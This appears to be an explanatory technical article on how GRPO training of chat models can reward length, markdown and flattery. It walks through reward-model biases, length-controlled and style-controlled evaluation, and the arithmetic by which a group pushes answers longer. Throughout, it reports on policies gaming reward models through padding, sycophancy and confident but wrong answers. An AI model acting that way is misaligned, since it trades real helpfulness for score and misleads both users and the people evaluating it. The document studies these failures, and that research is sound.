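# Verbosity and Stylistic Reward Hacking in GRPO Training of Chat Models

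## What is GRPO chat training, and when does style count as reward hacking?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for training language models, usually ones that can already follow instructions. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scoring system rates each one, and the algorithm makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced GRPO as a variant of the widely used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. PPO uses a second network, typically about as large as the language model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average score instead.

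A short program can check the final answer to a math problem, but no such program can tell a good chat reply from a poor one. Developers who run GRPO on chat prompts therefore use a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Reward models tend to overrate long answers, and often markdown formatting and a flattering tone as well, so a chat model can earn a higher score by changing only its style. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls exploiting writing style, particularly length, the most common form of reward hacking.

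### One prompt through one training step

Reinforcement learning researchers call the model in training the policy. Suppose a user asks it how to get limescale out of a kettle. The training program has the policy answer several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) used a fairly typical chat set-up, sampling eight answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model, with a limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than other methods because an answer's value in training depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to that prompt.

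Four answers are enough to show the arithmetic. The rewards below are invented.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boil equal parts vinegar and water, then rinse | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The vinegar instruction, plus: let it stand for half an hour, and boil and discard one kettle of fresh water before making tea | 2 | +1 | +0.53 |
| The vinegar instruction, plus a compliment on the question, a headed section on what limescale is, and a closing summary | 3 | +2 | +1.07 |
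| Scrub it with bleach | −2 | −3 | −1.60 |

The last column is the advantage, which decides what happens to each answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here G is the number of answers in the group, r_i is the reward of answer i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, about 1.87 in this case. The advantages in a group sum to zero. The plain vinegar answer is correct, but its reward equals the group mean, so its advantage is zero. The padded answer has twice the advantage of the one with useful detail. GRPO also gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so training makes the padded answer's compliment and closing summary more likely along with its mention of vinegar.

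The update then adjusts the policy's weights, written θ, to increase this objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}$$

Here 𝔼 is an average over prompts and sampled groups. The prompt is q, the i-th answer is o_i, its length in tokens is L_i, its t-th token is o_{i,t}, and the tokens before that one are o_{i,<t}. The policy being trained is π_θ, and π_old is the frozen copy that generated the answers. The ratio ρ measures how much a token's probability has changed since sampling, so a value of 1.1 means the token is now ten percent more probable.

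The clip limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. The objective stops growing once ρ rises above 1 + ε for an answer with a positive advantage, or falls below 1 − ε for an answer with a negative advantage. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update after each round of sampling, so ρ equaled 1 at each update and the clip had no effect.

The final term holds the policy near a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. D estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

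$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

Both probabilities refer to the token o_{i,t}. D is zero where the two models agree and positive where they differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*). PPO set-ups commonly subtract the KL penalty from the reward, but GRPO keeps it separate, so the advantage depends only on the reward scores. The penalty discourages all drift and does not specifically target length or formatting.

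Published versions of the objective vary. Umer and colleagues write one probability ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the factor 1/L_i. Omitting it changes how much weight a long answer carries in the update.

### What a reward model's score means

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people, or another language model, which answer is better. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, links those choices to scores:

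$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the rater chose, y_l is the answer the rater rejected, and r is the score the network assigns. Training adjusts the network to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability over all pairs. If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, about 88%.

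Only the gaps between a reward model's scores for the same prompt are meaningful. Adding ten to all of those scores would not change its predictions, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. *DeepSeekMath* pointed out that GRPO suits such scores well because it also compares answers to the same question. Subtracting the group mean removes the arbitrary constant. But the formula doesn't restrict what produces a gap. If the chosen answers in the data were usually longer, a model that adds to the score for length will predict the choices better. Umer and colleagues call any single score an incomplete proxy because it combines helpfulness, accuracy, safety and style into one number and loses the information about how they trade off.

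A verifier, the usual source of reward in mathematics and coding, returns 1 if the final answer matches or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Correct solutions of three lines and three pages both receive 1. If all the answers in a group are correct, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. By contrast, a learned reward model's scores rarely tie, so it will almost always rank the same group, and where the answers are equally useful the ranking may depend on style. Verifiers can be exploited too. Wang and colleagues note that a check on the final answer can reward a guess preceded by invented reasoning.

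Some teams rescale the learned score to the same range as a verifier's. Li and colleagues subtract a reference answer's raw score from the new answer's and apply the sigmoid σ to the difference, which makes the reward the Bradley–Terry probability that the new answer beats the reference. This reward can take any value between 0 and 1, so a longer or prettier answer can still change it.

### A test for stylistic reward hacking

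Wang and colleagues define reward hacking in terms of a true objective, which nobody can observe directly, and a proxy, which training maximises. Hacking occurs when optimisation shifts the policy toward outputs that score well on the proxy while the true objective gets worse. This definition seems too strict for style, because a policy that pads every answer with harmless filler may leave the information intact and only make the answer take longer to read.

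Stylistic reward hacking is a rise in reward through length, formatting or tone without a matching gain in what the reward is meant to measure. A workable test is whether the reward rises over training while human judgement, or a measure that discounts style, does not. Li and colleagues use the narrower term "length inflation" for answers that grow longer without a proportional gain in quality, as when their Qwen3-8B policy's answers on one benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Many cases will be mixed. If a policy's win rate against a fixed opponent rises by ten points, but by only three after a correction for length, some of the improvement is probably real, and there is no agreed threshold for calling the rest hacking.

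Longer replies alone don't prove reward hacking. In the kettle example, the advice to let the vinegar stand and to throw away the first boil adds about twenty words and keeps the user's tea from tasting of vinegar. The compliment, the section on limescale and the summary add more words but wouldn't change what the user does. *Does style matter?* (2024), an analysis by LMSYS, the group behind the voting site Chatbot Arena, also mentions that a step-by-step explanation can make a reply to a reasoning question both longer and better.

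Style also biases human judgments. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for one, and LMSYS found that length influenced those votes far more than any other style feature it measured. Since voters tend to favor longer answers, if they still don't prefer a policy that has become wordier, that is strong evidence of hacking, but if they do prefer it, the question stays open. Human evaluation is also expensive, so most papers on chat training use a language model as the judge and correct its judgments for style by regression. Two such corrections are common.

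### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. In its second version, GPT-4 Turbo supplies a baseline answer to each, and a judge, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, times 100. The benchmark's designers at first did not correct for length, because human raters had shown similar biases in their data. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) then showed how easily a developer could exploit the lack of a correction. The win rate of one model, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 22.9 when it was told to be concise to 64.3 when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

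Their correction tries to answer a counterfactual question: what would the win rate be if both answers were equally long? They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences with three terms:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \text{ on } x)=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\tfrac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}(\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b))}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

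The evaluated model is m, the baseline is b, and z_m and z_b are their answers to instruction x. The coefficients θ measure general strength, γ_x is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly a model's chance of winning depends on that difficulty. The length term divides the difference in length by its standard deviation across instructions, then applies tanh, a curve that flattens out, because extra words matter less when one answer is already much longer than the other. The coefficient φ measures how much the judge's verdicts on this model depend on length.

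After the fit, the method sets the length term to zero and recomputes the average:

$$\mathrm{winrate}^{LC}(m,b)=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

A model compared with itself still scores 50, and swapping the two models still turns a score of 30 into 70, so the corrected score can be read as an ordinary win rate. After the correction, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8 to 30.2. One model based on Mistral, with answers over a quarter longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9 to 30.0. The model whose score had ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 under different instructions now ranged from 41.9 to 51.6. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but with only 38 models and a p-value of 0.07, that improvement is plausible, not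 established.

The length correction can still be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were good and about as long as the baseline's. A naive regression then attributes the losses to short length, which raised the win rate from an uncorrected 3.7 to 25.9. Adding a mild penalty on large values of φ lowered this to 12.2, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

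The formula suggests another weakness, more relevant to GRPO. If a policy writes much longer answers than the baseline on nearly every instruction, the length feature stays close to 1. The regression then has little variation to help it separate the effect of length from the model's general strength, and the penalty on φ pushes it to credit strength, so the correction may remove too little. The experiment with verbose instructions is partly reassuring. Asking for detail moved the GPT-4 preview only from 50.0 to 51.6 after correction, but it moved Claude 2.1 from 25.3 to 30.3. The experiment can't show whether those five points are leftover length bias or real value in the added detail.

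### Style control

Style control extends the idea to markdown. LMSYS first applied it to the human votes on Chatbot Arena, where a Bradley–Terry regression already estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. The extended regression adds style features to the difference in strength:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma\cdot Z\big)$$

β is a model's strength. Z is a list of style differences between the two answers: length in tokens, and the numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists. The calculation divides each difference by the sum of the two values and then normalises it, so that 20 tokens against 40 counts as a large gap and 500 against 520 as a small one. The coefficients γ absorb the effect of style, and the ranking uses β alone. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text.

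Arena-Hard-Auto, usually shortened to Arena-Hard, is an automatic benchmark that also uses this correction. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected 500 demanding prompts from 200,000 that users had sent to Chatbot Arena. A judge, GPT-4 Turbo by default, first writes its own solution, then compares the evaluated model's answer with an older GPT-4's on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, because judges can favour an answer for its position. The benchmark's agreement with the human ranking was 98.6% when both used style control, and 94.4% when only the human votes did. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 as judges, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

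To see whether style alone could raise a score, Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct different instructions about how to write:

| Instruction to the model | Score without style control | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Avoid markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

They conclude that manipulating length or markdown cannot game the corrected score. The row for detail supports this, since a nine-point gain in the raw score becomes a small loss after correction. The markdown row supports it less clearly. The instruction to use markdown barely changed the raw score, but the corrected score fell almost seven points below the model's default. Perhaps the instruction made the content worse and the formatting hid this in the raw score, or perhaps the regression subtracts more for markdown than this model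 gained from it.

Both measures can overcorrect, because a regression attributes the effects of omitted variables to the included variables that correlate with them. When LMSYS controlled for markdown but not length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be longer. Neither regression includes useful detail as a variable. If a policy wins more often on the instructions where it writes more, and wins because the extra material helps, that benefit is counted in the length coefficient, and setting the coefficient to zero removes real quality along with the padding. LMSYS acknowledge that their analysis is observational and may miss such links. A flat length-controlled win rate is therefore good evidence of stylistic hacking but not proof of it.

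Neither correction changes the judge. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did and Anthropic's lower. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between the preferences of language-model judges and more concrete measures of alignment. A reward model trained on an AI judge's choices will also share some of that judge's biases. A policy may then score well with both because of a shared bias, and a correction for length and markdown will catch this only if the bias is toward length or markdown.

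Neither measure covers flattery. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji count and sentiment to the regression on human votes, with sentiment rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Sentiment is only a rough proxy for flattery, since a cheerful answer need not praise anyone. Arena's *sentiment control* page also cautions that a positive tone may go together with better answers.

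## Why do reward models score long, formatted and flattering answers higher?

The bias begins in the preference data. When people and AI judges compare two answers, they pick the longer one somewhat more often, and a reward model trained on their choices can turn that slight preference into a consistent bonus for length.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the longer answer won more than half of the pairs in three datasets. The share was 55.7% in WebGPT, where human annotators compared answers to open-ended questions, 59.6% in Stack, where upvotes on a technical question site decided the winner, and 63.1% in RLCD, where a language model was instructed to write better and worse replies. Voters on Chatbot Arena also tended to choose longer answers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) reported an average of 192 words in the answers that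 voters chose and 160 in those they rejected. With GPT-4 as the judge on AlpacaEval, the averages were 325 and 239, although stronger models may simply write more.

Formatting shows a similar imbalance. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train several popular open reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained technical jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

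### How a small lean becomes a fixed bonus

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how a lean can grow. Suppose raters chose the longer answer in a share p of the pairs, and a reward model could detect nothing about the answers except which was longer. Its predictions would fit the data best if it gave the longer answer a constant lead:

$$r(x,y_{\text{long}})-r(x,y_{\text{short}})=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For p = 0.6, the longer answer's lead is about 0.41. This accurately predicts how often raters choose the longer answer, since σ(0.41) is about 0.6, but it also ranks the longer answer first in every pair, including the 40% in which raters chose the shorter one. Real reward models detect much more than length, but when one can't separate two answers on substance, a length bonus like this can decide which scores higher.

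The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained gave nearly equal scores to both answers in most training pairs. When the gap was large, the longer answer usually scored higher, and most of the models' confident mistakes came from favoring the longer answer. The researchers suspect that a small set of easy pairs, in which length alone predicts the preferred answer, has an outsized influence on training.

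They also sampled eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and reward within each set of eight. The average correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. WebGPT had the strongest correlation even though its data favored longer answers the least. Its reward model was also the least accurate of the three, agreeing with the raters on only 61.5% of test pairs, which fits the idea that a reward model relies on length when it has learned little else.

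Length is also easy for a network to learn. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons whose activity tracks length, bold text and other surface features, and found them mainly in the early layers. Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features" because they remain when training reduces many human criteria to one score.

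The imbalance in the data explains some of the bias towards length, but not all of it. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD, which shows that a reward model can learn to favour length without the imbalance. On WebGPT the correlation fell to −0.13, and the reward model's accuracy dropped almost to chance. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) also suggests that the data matter, because giving less training weight to pairs with a longer chosen answer made a reward model better at rejecting wrong answers in an attractive style.

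### Length in early reinforcement learning

Before GRPO came into use, Singhal and colleagues measured how much of a policy's reward gain in training came from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on each dataset, then grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token bins. If the policy had improved in other ways, answers of the same length should have scored higher after training. The average gain within bins, divided by the total gain, gives the share of the gain that longer answers don't explain.

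They then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to answers of a target length and less to shorter or longer ones. The win rates below come from simulated human raters, who compared each trained policy with the model before reinforcement learning.

| Dataset | Mean tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
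|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost the entire gain in reward came from longer answers. The Stack figure may make the reward model look better than it is, because answers there were already close to the length limit and could not get much longer. The raters behind the near-equal win rates were language models, which may themselves favour length. The policies were also small and the reward models weak by today's standards, so the percentages are not estimates for current training.

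### Correlation across prompts and within a group

A correlation between length and reward can be misleading if it pools many prompts. A request for a travel plan might get 600-word answers that score around 5, while a question about a capital city gets one-line answers that score around 2. The pooled correlation would be strong even if longer answers to each prompt scored no higher than shorter ones. Differences between prompts can also hide a length bias among the answers to each prompt. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one within each prompt's group of answers.

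The correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 above are within-prompt figures. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, instead reports a pooled correlation of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five answers each, and concludes that length did not dominate the scores. Its data also show a mild within-prompt bias toward longer answers. The preferred answer was the longest of the five for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance, and preferred answers were on average 7.5% longer than rejected ones.

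The difference also matters for testing corrections. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) warn in *One Bias After Another* that a correction tuned on pooled data may not work for choosing among answers to one prompt.

Most work on formatting and tone compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, edited to differ in a single feature. This isolates the feature's effect better than a correlation can, but it doesn't measure how often answers in a GRPO group differ in that feature. If a policy never uses emojis, for example, training can't reinforce them even if the reward model prefers them.

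### Bold text, lists and emojis

Zhang and colleagues studied seven patterns: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. For each pattern except length, they collected 200 answers that contained it and made a copy of each with the pattern removed. If the pattern doesn't affect a scorer's choices, the original should win about half the time. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the original won, counting a tie as half a win.

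| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |

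All five reward models scored bold text higher, but their scores differed on almost every other feature. Responses with emojis won 97% of pairs with one model and 15% with another. A developer can't assume that a reward model scores formatting higher in general, and would need to test each feature.

Some of the variation follows the training data. In FsfairX's training data, links appeared in 2.15% of preferred answers and 1.89% of rejected ones, and the model scored the version with links higher in 64.5% of pairs. Exclamation marks were slightly rarer in preferred answers (15.4% against 15.9%), and the model usually scored answers with them lower. But exclamation marks were also slightly rarer in the preferred answers of the UltraFeedback dataset, and Zephyr, a model trained on it, favoured them in 72% of pairs.

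To test how little data it takes to create a bias, Zhang and colleagues first deleted every pair containing bold text or lists from a dataset of at most 71,600 pairs. A reward model trained on the rest scored answers with lists higher 51% of the time and answers with bold text higher 57.5% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list or bold text and the rejected answer was a copy without it. Adding list pairs amounting to 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, raised the preference for lists to 71.5%. Adding bold pairs amounting to 0.7% raised the preference for bold text to 88%.

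This experiment probably exaggerates how easily a bias arises in practice, because every added pair favored the formatted answer and the cleaned data contained no counterexamples. In ordinary data, answers with lists are sometimes rejected. Still, a rare pattern could easily appear in only a few dozen pairs, all with the same preference.

### Padding, vagueness and flattery

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared how reward models and people judged edited answers. Asking a language model to lengthen an answer would also change its wording, so they had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first lengthening the original and then shortening the longer version. They compared the two rewrites with each other. They did the same for list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user and echoing their language) and vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority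 judgment counted.

Four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs on average, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The rewriting instruction was to add length and change nothing else, so most people apparently saw the extra words as padding. In ordinary preference data the longer answer is usually the preferred one, probably because it often contains more. The reward models seem to have learned to favor longer answers even when the added length contributes no content.

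Jargon showed a similar gap, at 47.5% for the models and 20.9% for people. Vague answers, which touched on many points without developing any, scored higher about 61% of the time, and the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. The researchers kept the vague and specific versions at roughly the same length, so length doesn't explain that result. But the researchers served as the human judges for vagueness, and the questions were about their own field, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

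Lists were different in that people shared the reward models' preference. Reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Calling this a bias means arguing that people overrate lists, and their votes alone can't show whether they do.

The evidence is weakest for flattery. The four reward models favoured sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did. The AI judges in the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, favoured them in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A reward model trained on AI judgments could therefore pick up this preference even if one trained on human choices would not. The edits that made answers sycophantic were deliberately mild, so the result may not hold for heavier praise.

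Fein and colleagues report that sycophancy is among the biases that persist in five contemporary reward models, and that it was harder to isolate inside the network than length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Beigi and colleagues that exploits based on length and on sycophancy occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's internal representations. In that work, a policy trained to exploit one also exploited the other more.

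The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also favoured confident answers. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, although the direct version is more likely to mislead a reader.

### What newer reward models still get wrong

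Shinoda and colleagues tested five surface features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of an answer's words that also appear in the prompt. They split pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by whether the better answer had more or less of each feature. The reward model FsfairX picked the better answer 95.1% of the time when it was the longer one and 77.9% when it was the shorter one. The figures were 90.8% and 71.1% for exclamation marks, and 93.2% and 75.6% for paragraphs. Overlap with the prompt made little difference. The bold-text scores look unreliable because one subset gave exactly 66.67% or 100%, which suggests it had only a few pairs.

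Two other models looked almost unbiased on length. The 2-billion-parameter GRM scored 89.9% and 89.3% on the same split, and the 70-billion-parameter INF scored 96.7% and 95.7%. The shorter-answer pairs can't simply have been harder, because these models would have scored lower on them too. But both models did badly on a test where the answers differed more subtly in substance.

The benchmark *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three statements about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to the correct statement that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the statement false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raised the score to 4.66.

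The benchmark provides correct and incorrect answers to the same prompt, each written in a concise style, in detailed plain text, and in detailed markdown. In Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal comparisons both answers have the same style, and in Hard comparisons the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. A model that favors elaborate style therefore gets the Hard comparisons wrong. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on each category. A model can also score low on Hard because it is poor at spotting errors, so the drop from Normal to Hard is a better guide to style bias than the Hard score alone.

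In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report RM-Bench scores for older reward models and for their own series, which they trained on 26 million preference pairs selected with human and AI checks. The last model in the table was also trained on pairs whose original labels they had reversed.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Drop from Normal to Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 29.8 |
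| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 | 28.7 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 26.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 23.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 15.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 8.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 3.4 |

The best new reward models have lost most of their style bias, but the improvement is uneven. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Llama models were trained on the same data, yet the Qwen3 model's drop is almost twice as large.

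RM-Bench is a limited guide to chat training. Only 129 of its 1,327 prompts are open-ended chat; the rest cover mathematics, code and safety. On the chat prompts, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 351, a much wider difference than one policy would usually produce for one prompt. But as in RM-Bench, the answers GRPO compares for one prompt are often close in substance, and INF's results suggest that style has the most influence in such cases.

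### How much of the preference is legitimate?

Longer answers sometimes deserve their higher scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that removing all of the correlation between length and reward would also remove a real signal of quality. It cites work by Hu and colleagues in which reward scores rose with length when the extra words carried information.

Even the length-only reward in Singhal and colleagues' experiment seems to have produced more than padding. They also sampled eight answers from the untrained model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the policy trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The pattern was the same on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues hypothesize that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

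Developers who treat every preference for length as an error can make a reward model penalize length too much. Fein and colleagues gave reward models correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, then rewrote the correct ones from an average of 171 words to 477. An older model picked the correct solutions far more often after they were lengthened. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, picked them less often. Users might reasonably prefer shorter solutions, but these newer models sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

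It's also unclear at what length reward models stop favoring longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a result from Zhao and colleagues that the scores of an uncorrected reward model level off beyond roughly 100 tokens. If that held generally, a chat policy would gain little by writing more than a long paragraph. Yet Li and colleagues' Qwen3-8B policy already wrote far longer answers than that when training began, and their length still doubled. The relationship between length and score may differ between reward models, or a slope that looks flat across a whole dataset may still be enough to rank the answers within one group.

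## How does GRPO turn a preference for length into longer answers?

GRPO has no setting for length, but it makes answers longer when the longer answers to a prompt tend to score higher. Each update makes long answers slightly more likely, so the next groups of sampled answers are slightly longer on average, and the process repeats over hundreds of steps. The scores and lengths in one group are enough to calculate whether that group pushes answers longer or shorter, and how strongly.

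### The push from a single group

A language model stops writing by producing a special end token, so its answers get longer if training makes that token less likely. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, a paper on training models for mathematics and coding, used this fact to define the "length mass" of a group. A finished answer of L_i tokens has L_i − 1 ordinary tokens and one end token, and GRPO gives all of them the same advantage A_i. If each ordinary token counts as a push to continue and the end token as a push to stop, the total for the group is

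$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big[(L_i-1)A_i-A_i\big]=\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_iL_i-2\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i=\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_iL_i$$

The second sum is zero because the advantages in a group add up to zero. A positive total pushes the policy towards longer answers, and a negative total towards shorter ones.

Han and colleagues assume that a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The total then equals the group size times the standard deviation of the rewards times the difference in average length between correct and incorrect answers. They conclude that GRPO amplifies any existing relationship between correctness and length in the policy's own answers. On this view, the policy can't hack the reward through length, because writing more increases the reward only if longer answers are correct more often.

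That conclusion depends on the verifier. Han and colleagues don't analyse learned scores, but the sum is easy to extend to any reward by substituting the definition of the advantage:

$$\sum_i A_iL_i=\sum_i A_i(L_i-\bar L)=\frac{1}{\sigma_r}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(L_i-\bar L)=G\,\sigma_L\,\rho$$

Here r̄ and L̄ are the group's mean reward and mean length, σ_r and σ_L are the standard deviations of reward and length, and ρ is the within-group correlation between the two. The first step again uses the fact that the advantages sum to zero, and the last uses the definition of correlation. With a learned reward, the push depends on whether longer answers score higher, regardless of whether the cause is better answers or a biased reward model. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, ρ averaged between 0.55 and 0.72.

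Han and colleagues' count treats all tokens alike, although a policy rarely has much chance of stopping in the middle of a sentence. A simple model of stopping leads to the same sum without that assumption. Suppose the policy ends its answer with probability p after each token. An answer of L tokens then has probability (1 − p)^(L−1) · p, and the derivative of its logarithm with respect to the log-odds of stopping is 1 − pL. Weighting this by the advantages and summing over the group gives −p·ΣA_iL_i, so a positive ΣA_iL_i lowers the chance of stopping. Real policies also set their length through content, since an answer that opens by promising seven tips has to be long. The sum therefore indicates the direction and relative strength of the effect on length, but it doesn't predict how many tokens an update will add.

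In mathematics, training often favors shorter answers instead. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) compared the lengths of right and wrong answers on the MATH500 benchmark. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,518 tokens when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct averaged 477 and 815. These averages pool many problems, and hard problems produce both longer answers and more errors, so the gap among answers to one problem may be smaller. But when the researchers trained models with either PPO or GRPO on competition problems that the model could sometimes solve, answers became shorter as accuracy rose.

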